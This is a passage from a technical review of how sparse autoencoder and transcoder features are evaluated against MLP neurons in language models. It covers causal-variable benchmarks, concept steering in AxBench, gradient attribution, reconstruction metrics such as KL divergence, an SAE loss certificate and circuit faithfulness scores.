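A low score can also result from an incorrect causal model. No method did well on the carry variable, and Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma-2 results as at chance. The language model may not use a carry, or it may represent one in a form that these linear methods cannot isolate. Features can be compared on a variable only if at least one method finds good evidence that the variable exists.

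The plain dimensions here were residual-stream coordinates, so the results leave open how MLP neurons would have performed.

The BlackboxNLP 2025 shared task invited other researchers to improve on these baselines. Only one team entered the causal-variable track, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). It submitted two extensions of DAS with nonlinear functions and no new SAE method. The simpler extension raised average accuracy on Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for continents, from 58% to 70% for countries, and from 63% to 72% for languages. On the carry variable, it scored 53%, compared with 54% for ordinary DAS.

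The shared task therefore raised the supervised reference score but didn't change the comparison between SAE features and plain dimensions. Higher accuracy also may not mean better features. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough method can learn to produce a variable that the language model doesn't have. They call for more controls, though it is mildly reassuring that the simpler extension did about as well as the more flexible one.

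### Steering towards a concept

RAVEL and MIB replace a feature's value with the value it has on another input. Steering usually changes the value by more than this, to make the model write about a chosen subject whatever the prompt. Steering is closer to how people use features in practice, but it is a weaker test of mechanism because the edited activations may be unlike any that arise naturally.

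In AxBench, a model receives an ordinary instruction, such as a request for a poem, while the researcher steers it towards a concept. Another language model rates the response from 0 to 2 for how well it includes the concept, how well it follows the instruction, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give an overall score of 1.2, while a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. An edit that has no effect therefore scores zero in AxBench, but 0.50 in RAVEL. The ratings for instructions and fluency penalise general damage, but AxBench doesn't test whether steering towards one concept also changes how the model treats related ones.

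Wu and colleagues found that prompting worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs also trailed a very simple method called difference-in-means, which needs only a small set of labelled texts:

w = average activation on texts with the concept − average activation on texts without it

Researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of w to its activations. Wu and colleagues used 144 training texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. They also introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering from the same small dataset. Its performance came close to that of prompting and fine-tuning.

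Prompting is a hard baseline to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions. It is a fair standard for anyone who wants to control a model, but a poor test of whether a feature represents a concept. The result for difference-in-means is more relevant here, since difference-in-means and SAE latents both steer along a single direction. Difference-in-means still has an advantage, because it uses labelled examples of the exact concept, while an SAE latent has only a label that someone else attached to it.

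Arad, Mueller and Belinkov responded in *SAEs Are Good for Steering If You Select the Right Features* (2025) that SAEs steer well once researchers choose latents by their effect on the model's output. A latent can be active on texts about baseball but have little influence on what the model writes next. If AxBench assigned such a latent to the concept "baseball", the SAE would score badly even if another of its latents steered the model towards baseball effectively.

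Jørgensen and Hansen used this idea in their version of the AxBench test on Gemma-2-9B. They compared each latent's activity with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and matched a latent to a tag if it was active on most posts with the tag and few without it. They then discarded latents with a low output score, the measure of steering ability proposed by Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, and kept the 50 best matches. To steer, they set the latent to a fixed value α and added the reconstruction error back:

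x′ = x̂(h with hᵢ = α) + (x − x̂)

For each latent, they tried strengths from 100 to 575, chose the one that worked best on some of the 20 instructions, and measured performance on the rest.

Jørgensen and Hansen's steering result comes close to the level of LoRA fine-tuning, which supports the argument that selection matters. But it describes the best matches from a large dictionary, while the reference LoRA score comes from AxBench, which did not filter its concepts by how well a method could steer towards them. The result is good evidence that some SAE latents steer well, but much weaker evidence about a typical latent. They also found that latents from both sparser and denser SAEs could steer, although earlier work had linked successful steering to high sparsity.

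### Whether activations reveal which features to change

Researchers often find a feature by measuring how its activity varies with some behaviour, then change the feature in the hope of altering that behaviour. The dispute over AxBench raises the general question of when this works, which Guo, Li and Chen (2026) investigated in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

A feature can predict a model's output without affecting it. Suppose that two coordinates of an activation vector are equal on every natural text, and that the model's output depends only on the second. The first coordinate then predicts the output perfectly, but increasing it alone has no effect. Natural text can't reveal this, because the two coordinates never differ there.

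Guo and colleagues generalise the example. Let F(H) be the model's output, such as the log-probability of the right answer, as a function of its activations H. Let ζ be a direction in which the observed activations never vary, and x₁ one of the observed vectors. Now define another function:

G(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

F and G agree on every observed vector, so every correlation, statistical test and probe gives the same result for both. But an edit with a component along ζ affects F and G differently, and a suitable choice of ζ can make the difference arbitrarily large in either direction. Scores based only on activations and outputs therefore cannot determine the effect of such an edit.

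How much this matters in practice depends on assumptions about the model and on how varied the data is. The argument allows functions that a real network might never learn. In the experiments, each group of comparable prompts had at most 11 members, so the observed differences spanned at most ten dimensions, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside them. A larger sample would cover more directions, but perhaps not all those an intervention uses.

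With access to the model's weights, a researcher can do better. Guo and colleagues define the attribution of an edit Δ as its approximate effect, averaged over prompts:

α(Δ) = average of Δ(H) · ∇F(H)

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the sensitivity of the output to a small change in each activation, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt. Guo and colleagues compared attribution with the prediction of a linear probe, which estimates the effect of an edit from how the output and the feature's activity vary together across prompts. They show that the difference between the two predictions has exactly three sources:

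- The output may respond nonlinearly, so that the trend across prompts differs from the model's local sensitivity.
- Other activations may vary along with the feature in natural text but stay fixed during the edit.
- The size of the edit may vary with the model's sensitivity. This can happen when a researcher deletes a feature, because the change is larger on prompts where the feature is more active.

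Guo and colleagues tested SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B on tasks such as naming capitals, completing patterns and arithmetic. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language people speak in Turkey. Deleting the latent ranked first by an activation-based selection method barely changed that probability, but deleting the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't indicate how common it is.

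The aggregate results are better evidence. For the latents with the largest probe coefficients, the coefficients overstated the effect of a small steering edit about 130- to 400-fold, depending on the model. Attribution matched the effect almost exactly, but this was almost guaranteed because attribution uses the gradient, which is by definition the response to a very small change.

Deleting latents is a harder test because the change is larger. Among deletions that had any effect, attribution predicted the right direction in 91% to 97% of cases and the probe in 17% to 35%. The probe's figures are worse than guessing partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong. The probe read only the last token, so it predicted no effect for any latent that was active only on earlier ones. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly avoided this problem but still overstated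 the effects.

Attribution also led to better choices of latents. In each of 28 cases, Guo and colleagues moved every candidate latent by its maximum observed activation and identified the one with the largest steering effect. Attribution ranked that latent first in 16 cases, the activation-based method in three, and the probe coefficient in one. When they instead deleted sets of up to ten latents on new prompts, the sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficients on every model and task. The activation-based method was more competitive with attribution, and did better on average for Gemma-2-2B.

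Activation-based selection sometimes works. Jørgensen and Hansen found that latents chosen only by their match to labelled text, without the output score, were surprisingly effective at producing the labelled concept. The two results are compatible because a selection method can find useful latents without ranking them correctly or predicting the size of their effects. The studies also used different tests. Jørgensen and Hansen checked whether the model wrote about a subject, while Guo and colleagues measured the probability of one particular answer.

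This problem affects some benchmarks in this section more than others. MIB and SAEBench's version of RAVEL both train their masks on the results of interventions, so they select features by their effects. AxBench chooses latents by their published labels, most of which describe the texts that activate the latents. A poor choice of latent may therefore explain a low AxBench score, but it is less likely to explain the weak SAE results in MIB.

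Attribution has limits as a selection method too. When Guo and colleagues moved latents by five times their maximum activation, attribution's predictions were off by more than half the predicted size for most latents. Researchers who plan to steer strongly therefore need to test the effect directly at the strength they intend to use. Attribution also measures only the effect on a chosen output. A latent with a high attribution for "Turkish" might also change the model's answers about Turkey's capital, and detecting that requires an isolation test.

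## Testing whether features reproduce what the model computes

Tests of reproduction remove whatever the chosen features don't account for and measure how much of the model's behaviour remains, whereas the intervention tests change a few features and leave the rest of the model alone. In one version of the reproduction test, a researcher replaces a whole activation vector with its reconstruction from the features and runs the model on ordinary text. In the other, the researcher keeps a small circuit of features for one task and disables all the other features.

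### Replacing a layer by its reconstruction

The cheapest measure is explained variance, which doesn't require running the rest of the model. Let y be the true vector, ŷ the reconstruction, and ȳ the average of y over the text:

FVU = (average of ‖y − ŷ‖²) / (average of ‖y − ȳ‖²)

explained variance = 1 − FVU

FVU stands for fraction of variance unexplained. A reconstruction that always equals the average vector has an FVU of 1, and a worse one has an FVU above 1.

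Explained variance weights errors in every direction equally, although later layers may use some directions much more than others. Suppose a layer's output has a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and later layers use only the second. A reconstruction that keeps only the first direction explains 99% of the variance but loses everything the later layers use. Keeping only the second would leave the model's predictions unchanged, despite explaining just 1% of the variance.

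The usual measure of the effect on predictions, when the model runs on ŷ instead of y, is loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_rec) / (L_zero − L_orig)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual next token. L_orig is the loss of the unmodified model, L_rec is the loss when the reconstruction replaces the original vector, and L_zero is the loss when zeros replace it. If these are 3.0, 3.2 and 8.0, the score is (8.0 − 3.2) / (8.0 − 3.0) = 0.96.

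The score depends heavily on L_zero. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so L_zero is very high. Zeroing a single feed-forward layer usually does much less damage. If it raised the loss only to 3.5, the same reconstruction loss of 3.2 would give a score of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.60. A residual-stream SAE could therefore score 0.96 and a set of neurons 0.60 even though both damage the model equally. Reporting the three losses along with the ratio avoids this problem.

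Loss recovered also ignores how the model distributes probability among the tokens that did not come next. Suppose the next token is "Paris" and the original model gives 0.5 to "Paris", 0.4 to "London" and 0.1 to "Rome". If the modified model gives 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, its loss on this token is the same, but its predictions have clearly changed. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence detects the difference:

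KL(p‖q) = sum over tokens t of p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

where p is the original distribution and q the modified one. It is 0 if the two are identical, and about 0.42 in this example with natural logarithms. KL divergence is the better measure of faithfulness to the model, because it takes the model's own output as the target, whereas a reconstruction could lower the loss on some tokens and raise it on others without changing the average.

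The full set of MLP neurons scores perfectly on all of these measures by construction, so only tests of sparse versions of the neurons are informative.

### Pruned neurons against transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues (2025), who developed a widely used method for tracing computations through transcoders, reported that pruned neurons did worse than transcoders on both variance and KL. Shabalin and Piotrowski found the same on Gemma 3 4B. When they kept only the top k neurons in each layer and changed nothing else, KL was high and FVU was above 1.

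They suspect that the high FVU arises because Gemma 3 normalises the feed-forward output. Normalisation rescales the pruned vector to roughly the length of the full one, whether or not the two point the same way. The squared distance between two vectors of equal length with a cosine of c is 2(1 − c) times their squared length, so the squared error exceeds the squared length of the original whenever c is below 0.5.

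A small correction changed the result. If y is now the pruned output of the layer, the corrected output is

ŷ = W y + b

where W is a square matrix that starts as the identity and b is a constant vector. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained W and b for 10,000 steps on web text. With this correction, pruned neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders, though their FVU remained substantially higher. The pattern held across the other models they tested.

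Because W is linear, applying it to a sum of neuron contributions is the same as applying it to each value vector:

W(a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …) = a₁(Wv₁) + a₂(Wv₂) + …

Each neuron therefore activates under the same conditions as before, but writes in a slightly different direction. For Gemma 3 4B, W has about 6.6 million weights per layer, compared with about 1.3 billion in a transcoder with 262,144 latents. The corrected neurons are not exactly the model's own features, but they are much closer to them than a dictionary trained from scratch.

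Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture improves reconstruction without mattering to the model's behaviour. Further variants of the correction support this interpretation. One adds a skip connection, a linear function of the layer's input that bypasses the neurons. Another also gives each neuron an extra correction that applies when that neuron is active. These terms reduced FVU but not KL, so at least some of the variance they recovered had little effect on the model's predictions.

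It is unclear how much the extra terms reduce FVU. According to the main text, they close some of the gap. But the appendix places transcoders between the version with only W and the version with a skip connection, which would mean that neurons with a skip connection also beat transcoders on FVU.

A more serious concern is that the correction was trained to reduce both FVU and KL, while the paper describes no similar KL training for the transcoders. If a transcoder is trained only to reconstruct a layer's output, its training does not favour the directions that matter most for predictions. The obvious control is to add the same kind of linear map to each transcoder's output and train it in the same way. Without that control, the result shows that a few dozen neurons per layer retain most of what is needed for the model's predictions, but not how much of the transcoders' deficit comes from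 their features.

Transcoders did better on the Replacement Score, which applies to attribution graphs. An attribution graph traces how strongly features influence one another and the output on a single prompt, and includes error nodes for whatever the features fail to reconstruct. The score is the share of influence from the input to the output that passes through features instead of error nodes. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured it on 30 short prompts and matched the number of active units (L0). Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons at an L0 between about 10 and 100, the range researchers use in practice, but TopK transcoders did not.

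The Replacement Score and KL can disagree because the score counts every path through an error node against the features, even when a linear correction could repair the error. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore group the score with measures of reconstruction, and argue that KL matters more if the replacement is meant to explain the model's behaviour without error nodes.

### A certificate for an SAE

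KL and loss are averages over a sample of text, and neither comes with a standard for what score is good enough. In June 2026, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal proposed one in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They replace the activation at one layer with its SAE reconstruction and use the modified model to derive an upper limit on the original model's loss on new text. If that limit is lower than the loss from assigning every token equal probability, they count the SAE as preserving enough information to certify the model.

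The limit rests on an inequality with three terms:

R(M) ≤ R(proxy) + ε + Δη

R(M) is the original model's expected loss, and R(proxy) is the model's loss when it runs on the SAE reconstruction. The proxy may use only latents from a fixed pool. The researchers built this pool beforehand by running the SAE on separate calibration text and collecting every latent that was ever among the most active. The gap ε is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the model with the unrestricted SAE. Taking the absolute value for each text prevents increases on some texts from cancelling decreases on others. η is the probability that a new text requires a latent outside the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that this could cause.

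Δ is finite only if the loss has a maximum, so Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal mix the model's predictions half and half with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The certificate also adds an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows.

For layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, the three terms are 6.21, 0.92 and 0.05 bits, which add up to about 7.17. With 10,000 test sequences, the allowance raises the limit to 7.92 bits. The model's measured loss is 5.29 bits, and uniform guessing would give 16.97. An optional, stricter version of the certificate covers every possible pool of the same size and raises the limit to 13.74 bits.

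Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal obtained useful limits for SAEs on GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but not at every layer of Llama-3-8B:

| SAE layer in Llama-3-8B | Same most likely token as the original | KL divergence (bits) | Loss with the SAE (bits) | Limit without sampling error (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.8% | 12.05 | 15.72 | 26.29 |
| 12 | 14.7% | 7.70 | 12.13 | 19.32 |
| 16 | 18.1% | 5.93 | 10.72 | 17.05 |
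| 20 | 36.2% | 3.87 | 8.73 | 12.52 |
| 30 | 67.0% | 1.11 | 6.21 | 7.17 |

The test is very lenient, since layer 20 passes even though the modified model agrees with the original on the most likely token only 36% of the time. When the SAE almost always raises the loss, R(proxy) is about R(M) + ε, so the limit is roughly R(M) + 2ε + Δη. If the pool never fails, an SAE on this model could add up to about 5.8 bits of loss per token and still pass.

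The certificate also adds nothing to what is known about the original model's loss, which a researcher can measure directly. Doing so on the same 10,000 sequences gives a limit of 5.50 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal acknowledge this and present the certificate as a test of the SAE. For that purpose, ε, η and the KL divergence are more informative than the pass-or-fail result based on them.

The value of η depends on how much text went into the pool. For Llama-3-8B, increasing the calibration text from 0.28 million to 2.24 million tokens reduced η from 24.7% to 0.3% and lowered the limit from 12.05 to 7.92 bits, while the other two terms barely changed. An SAE can therefore appear less trustworthy just because the pool is too small.

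Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed an SAE's reconstruction error through the layers after it. Error from SAEs at layers 4 and 8 grew sharply within one or two layers and eventually exceeded 11 bits, while error from SAEs at layers 24 to 30 started small and grew little. The same reconstruction error can thus cause very different damage depending on where it enters the model, which is another reason to compare the KL of neurons and latents at the same layer. The differences between layers were much smaller in GPT-2 Small.

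The evaluation may also understate the quality of the SAEs for the early layers of Llama-3-8B. It kept only the 64 largest latents, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal note that each SAE may not have been trained with this rule. Forcing an SAE to use fewer latents than it normally does would increase its reconstruction error.

### Faithfulness and completeness of a circuit

Replacing a layer on general text tests everything the layer does. Circuit tests check only whether a small set of units is enough for one task. They can also compare neurons and latents by counting how many units of each kind the task requires.

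Arora and colleagues define a circuit's nodes as individual units at individual token positions, so the same neuron at two positions counts as two nodes. They test a circuit by applying mean ablation to every unit outside it. This fixes each of those units at its average activation over a dataset, which removes its information about the particular sentence. Setting units to zero is simpler, but may produce activation vectors unlike any that normally occur in the model.

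The tests also need a measure m of the behaviour. For a sentence that begins "The parents", m can be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", where a logit is the model's raw score for a token before it becomes a probability. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, C̄ for all the units outside the circuit, and ∅ for the model with every unit ablated. Then

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

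completeness = [m(C̄) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

with each difference averaged over the test sentences before the division. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The name is confusing, because a lower completeness score means a more complete circuit.

| Units left active | Logit difference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 5.0 | |
| None of them | 1.0 | |
| Only the circuit | 4.6 | Faithfulness = 3.6 / 4 = 0.9 |
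| Everything except the circuit | 1.8 | Completeness = 0.8 / 4 = 0.2 |

In this example, the circuit accounts for 90% of the effect, and ablating it removes 80%. A circuit can be faithful but seriously incomplete. If a model has two groups of neurons that can each produce the right verb alone, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1, the worst value, because the other group still produces the right verb when the circuit is ablated.

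Averaging before the division can hide errors on individual sentences. If the full model's logit difference is 5 on two sentences, a circuit with differences of 3 and 7 has a faithfulness of 1. The spread across sentences is therefore worth reporting too.

The score also depends on the type of ablation. Mueller and colleagues replace the ablated activations with those from a counterfactual input, such as the same sentence changed so that a different answer is right. Replacing every activation makes the model assign a higher probability to the counterfactual's answer, so m(∅) is negative. If m(∅) were −5 in the example above and the circuit's result stayed at 4.6, faithfulness would be 9.6 / 10 = 0.96 instead of 0.9. Faithfulness scores from studies that use different ablations are therefore not directly comparable.

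### One score for circuits of every size

Faithfulness usually increases with the size of a circuit, so any single size favours some methods over others. MIB's circuit track instead evaluates circuits that contain 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's connections. Mueller and colleagues plot faithfulness f against the share k of connections and summarise the curve in two ways:

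CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with both integrals running from k = 0 to k = 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, is the area under the curve, and higher is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, and 0 is best.

The two differ because faithfulness can exceed 1. Many models contain components that push against the right answer, and a circuit without them can outperform the full model. Suppose three methods have constant faithfulness at almost every size:

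| Faithfulness | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The method in the last row has the highest CPR because it finds components that help with the task, but its circuits explain the model poorly because they perform better than the model does. CPR is the right metric for finding out what makes a model succeed at a task, while CMD is the right one for explaining the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Only CMD measures faithfulness as this report defines it.

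Results from the BlackboxNLP shared task show that CPR can rise with little or no change in CMD. The circuit track included indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". On indirect object identification with GPT-2 Small, Arad and colleagues report a CPR of 1.85 and a CMD of 0.03 for a standard attribution method. An ensemble of several methods raised CPR to 2.43, but its CMD was also 0.03.

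The two scores in each pair must come from different sets of circuits. On the same circuits, CPR cannot exceed 1 + CMD (1.03 here), because f is never greater than 1 + |1 − f|. The researchers may have ranked components by positive effect for one score and by size of effect for the other. Anyone who reports both scores should say how they selected the circuits for each.

Neither measure is well suited to very sparse circuits, because both integrate over k on a linear scale. Circuits with less than 1% of the connections cover only 1% of the range. If one method reached full faithfulness with 0.02% of the connections and another needed 2%, their CMD scores might differ by no more than about 0.02, although one circuit would be 100 times larger. A plot of faithfulness against the logarithm of circuit size is more useful for comparing sparse features.

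Most circuits in MIB consist of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, so the scores rank methods of finding circuits but provide little evidence about features. For smaller units, Arad and colleagues count a circuit that includes 10% of the coordinates of a block's output as having 10% of that block's outgoing connections. Random circuits have a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75, compared with 0.10 or less for the best methods on nearly every task.

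A low CMD does not prove that a method has found the right components. To check whether methods find them, Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to implement a known circuit. They scored each method by AUC, counting the connections inside the circuit as positive examples. The attribution methods that Arad and colleagues list scored between 0.71 and 0.81, and random ranking scored 0.44. The method with the CMD of 0.03 on GPT-2 Small scored lowest of these attribution methods, at 0.71, while one with a worse CMD of 0.29 scored 0.78. This evidence is limited because it comes from one small artificial model, but it is a reason not to treat faithfulness as proof that a method has found the model's mechanism.

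### Circuits of neurons and circuits of latents

Arora and colleagues used circuit tests to compare neurons with SAE latents on subject–verb agreement, a task from a benchmark by Marks and colleagues (2025). The task has four sentence templates, from "The parents" to longer forms such as "The athlete that the managers like", in which another noun comes between the subject and its verb. Each sentence is paired with a counterfactual that changes the subject from singular to plural, or the reverse. For each template, Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 held-out pairs to test it.

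The model was Llama 3.1 8B. The raw units were MLP activations, MLP outputs, attention outputs and residual-stream coordinates. The SAE latents came from Llama Scope, a published collection of SAEs, and covered the same sites except the MLP activations.

To choose a circuit, Arora and colleagues estimated each unit's effect and kept the units with the highest scores. They began with integrated gradients, an established attribution method:

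score of unit v = Δv × (average of ∂m/∂v along the path)

Here Δv is the change in the unit's activation between the counterfactual sentence and the original. The method moves the activation from one value to the other in ten steps and averages the gradient ∂m/∂v over them, which takes ten backward passes.

These scores produced the hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP activations and circuits of MLP outputs, at similar faithfulness and completeness. The distribution of scores may help explain this difference, in addition to the privileged basis. A few MLP activations had very large scores, so a small number of them could account for much of the effect. The highest-scoring MLP activations were spread fairly evenly across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

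Even so, circuits of SAE latents remained somewhat smaller. Arora and colleagues closed this gap by changing the attribution method to RelP, which they and Jafari and colleagues (2025) developed at about the same time. RelP works in three steps:

1. It runs the model normally on the sentence.
2. For the backward pass, it treats the nonlinear parts as constants at the values they had on that sentence. These are the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation, and the factor by which the gate's nonlinearity multiplies its input.
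3. It multiplies Δv by the gradient through this simplified model.

Gated layers need one further adjustment because they multiply two quantities that both depend on the input, so every path through them would otherwise count double. If the gate contributes 3 and the other branch 2, their product is 6. Multiplying each factor by its gradient gives 3 × 2 = 6 for the gate and 2 × 3 = 6 for the other branch, a total of 12. RelP halves the gradients at this point so that the scores add up to 6.

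RelP uses the simplified model only to rank units. The faithfulness and completeness tests run on the original model, so inaccuracies in the simplified model could lead to a worse circuit but could not inflate its score.

With RelP, about 200 MLP neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons at each token position, so this is fewer than one in 2,000 even counting only one position. RelP improved the circuits of MLP-output SAEs only slightly and did not improve those of residual-stream SAEs. Neurons and MLP-output latents ended up about equally sparse. Much of the latents' apparent advantage in this test therefore came from comparing them with MLP outputs and from using an attribution method that worked less well for neurons.

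RelP is less clearly better at finding larger components. On MIB's circuit track for Llama 3.1, it tied with a simpler gradient method at an average CMD of 0.08, and each method did better on some tasks. Arora and colleagues describe RelP as the best method on MIB despite this tie.

They also tested RelP and integrated gradients without counterfactual sentences, since natural text rarely comes in matched pairs. A unit's score then depends on its whole activation instead of the change Δv. The neurons again needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives. The result also held with ablated units set to zero instead of their means.

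### Errors that count as nodes

An SAE's reconstruction is incomplete, so a circuit made only of latents could not reach full faithfulness. Arora and colleagues followed the benchmark's standard procedure, which lets the reconstruction error enter the circuit as a single node if its attribution score is high enough. In Llama 3.1 8B, such a node is a vector of 4,096 numbers and can contain information from any number of concepts, yet it counts as only one node in the circuit's size.

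This procedure favours the SAEs, because a neuron circuit has no error nodes. If neurons match latents here, they would probably do better than latents in a test that excluded the errors. A few error nodes might also account for much of an SAE circuit's faithfulness, in which case the circuit's small size would not make it easier to interpret. Such a comparison should therefore report how many error nodes each circuit contains and how faithful the circuit is when they are ablated.

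The type of SAE also matters. Arora and colleagues describe ablating only one kind of unit in each test. When they test MLP neurons, the attention layers still run in full, including those that carry the subject's number to the verb's position. A circuit on the residual stream has to carry all the information passing through each layer, which is a much harder test. The fair comparison is therefore between MLP activations and SAEs on MLP outputs. The study did not include transcoders.

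### Gemma, and a task with several steps

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement test on Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and on Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs of about 16,000. On the 2B model, MLP activations again gave circuits about 100 times smaller than MLP outputs did, and the result was similar on the 9B model. Widening the SAEs had little effect on circuit size.

Neurons perform slightly less well relative to SAE latents on Gemma than on Llama. Arora and colleagues describe the Gemma neurons as competitive with latents and approaching their performance. This supports the view that neurons are a strong baseline, but it does not show that fewer neurons than latents are needed on every model.

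They also traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B answers 50 questions that require several steps, such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the automatic procedure returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 of these whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues (2025) had found similar groups in another model using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents can write to several layers.

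To test the groups, Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations of all neurons in a group by a constant between −4 and 4. Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as their labels suggested. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer. Across the 50 questions, steering a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

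This is good evidence that some individual neurons have understandable effects, but weaker evidence about the circuit as a whole, because the researchers hand-picked 23 of 257 neurons and chose a steering strength for each group. They had also excluded 12 neurons from their circuits in advance.

### What limits the circuit results

The near-perfect scores come from four sentence templates and 160 test pairs. In real text, subjects and verbs appear in many more arrangements, and a circuit that handles all of them might need many more neurons. The measure m compares only two forms of one verb, so a circuit could have a faithfulness of 1 even if the ablated model gave most of its probability to unrelated words. KL divergence between the full and ablated models would detect this, and researchers could report it for circuits as well as for whole-layer replacements.

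Neuron circuits are also hard for a person to study because of their size. Even 200 neurons, a small fraction of the model, are a lot to examine, and a circuit also includes the connections between them. When Arora and colleagues selected connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. They name the number of neurons as a limitation and suggest grouping related neurons automatically.

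The neurons in a faithful circuit may also be hard to describe. In a circuit for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", the highest-scoring neuron on the subject noun was in layer 19. Its automatic description for positive activations was the presence of "podem", a Portuguese word for "can" with a plural subject. The description for negative activations mentioned only direct references to objects or concepts. Arora and colleagues read the texts that activated the neuron most and found that its negative activations respond to plural subjects in English, which explains its role in the task.

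## Checking whether learned features correspond to anything in the model

A transcoder can score well on tests of its descriptions, probes and reconstruction even if its latents don't correspond to anything in the layer it imitates. To check for this, researchers compare the latents with the layer's own neurons and with latents from another training run. They also compare how the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in their input.

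### Matching directions by cosine similarity

The simplest comparison uses only the weights. For each latent, the researcher takes its decoder direction d and finds the neuron whose value vector is most similar:

best match = maximum over neurons i of cos(d, vᵢ)

The same search in reverse finds the best latent for each neuron.

Ye and colleagues ran both searches at layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B, using a Gemma Scope transcoder.

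| Best cosine | Neurons (9,216) | Transcoder latents (16,384) |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 527 (5.7%) | 527 (3.2%) |
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 4,909 (53%) | 5,022 (31%) |
| Below 0.3 | 3,780 (41%) | 10,835 (66%) |

The researchers counted pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 as aligned and features below 0.3 as unaligned. They chose these cut-offs by sampling pairs from each range of cosine similarity and comparing the texts that activated the two features. Pairs below 0.3 almost never had the same meaning. Just over 60% of pairs above 0.9 did, so many of the 527 aligned pairs may differ in meaning.

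A cosine of 0.3 is still well above chance, because the best of 16,384 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space typically has a cosine of only about 0.08. A latent that mixes n orthogonal value vectors equally has a cosine of 1/√n with each, which is 0.71 for n = 2 and 0.5 for n = 4, and first falls below 0.3 at n = 12. The unaligned latents are therefore unlikely to be simple sums of a few value vectors, but they could be sums of many.

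Some of these latents could also be copies of neurons. A latent that copies a neuron's negative side has a cosine close to −1 with v. The search formula that Ye and colleagues print misses such a latent because it doesn't take the cosine's absolute value. A reimplementation should compare each latent with both v and −v.

Ye and colleagues then rated samples of aligned and unaligned features by hand. Superficial features respond to surface patterns such as a particular word, and conceptual features respond to broader topics.

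| Features | Superficial | Conceptual | Uninterpretable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 7 | 16 | 27 | 50 |
| Unaligned neurons | 1 | 8 | 41 | 50 |
| Unaligned latents | 6 | 14 | 23 | 43 |

The last row adds up to 43, but the paper's text gives the conceptual share as 28%, which is 14 out of 50, so seven ratings seem to be missing. Even if all seven were uninterpretable, 40% of the unaligned latents would still have a recognisable pattern, compared with 46% of the aligned features and 18% of the unaligned neurons.

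Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have split the neurons' mixed meanings into simpler parts, or that it may have learned features that the layer doesn't have. Their ratings can't distinguish between these explanations, because a feature that the layer doesn't have can also activate on recognisable text.

### Latents that copy a single neuron

Shabalin and Piotrowski use a stricter match. They call a latent a neuron feature if its decoder matches a neuron's value vector and its encoder matches one of that neuron's two effective encoders. Both cosine similarities must exceed a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7.

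The encoder condition matters because two features can write in the same direction but activate on different text. Shabalin and Piotrowski took latents from Gemma 3 4B whose decoders had a cosine of at least 0.8 with a neuron, and tested whether the neuron's activation predicted when the latent was active. The median AUC was about 0.61, not far above chance, for encoder cosines between 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.998 for those above 0.85. This may help explain why some of Ye and colleagues' pairs, matched on decoders alone, had different meanings.

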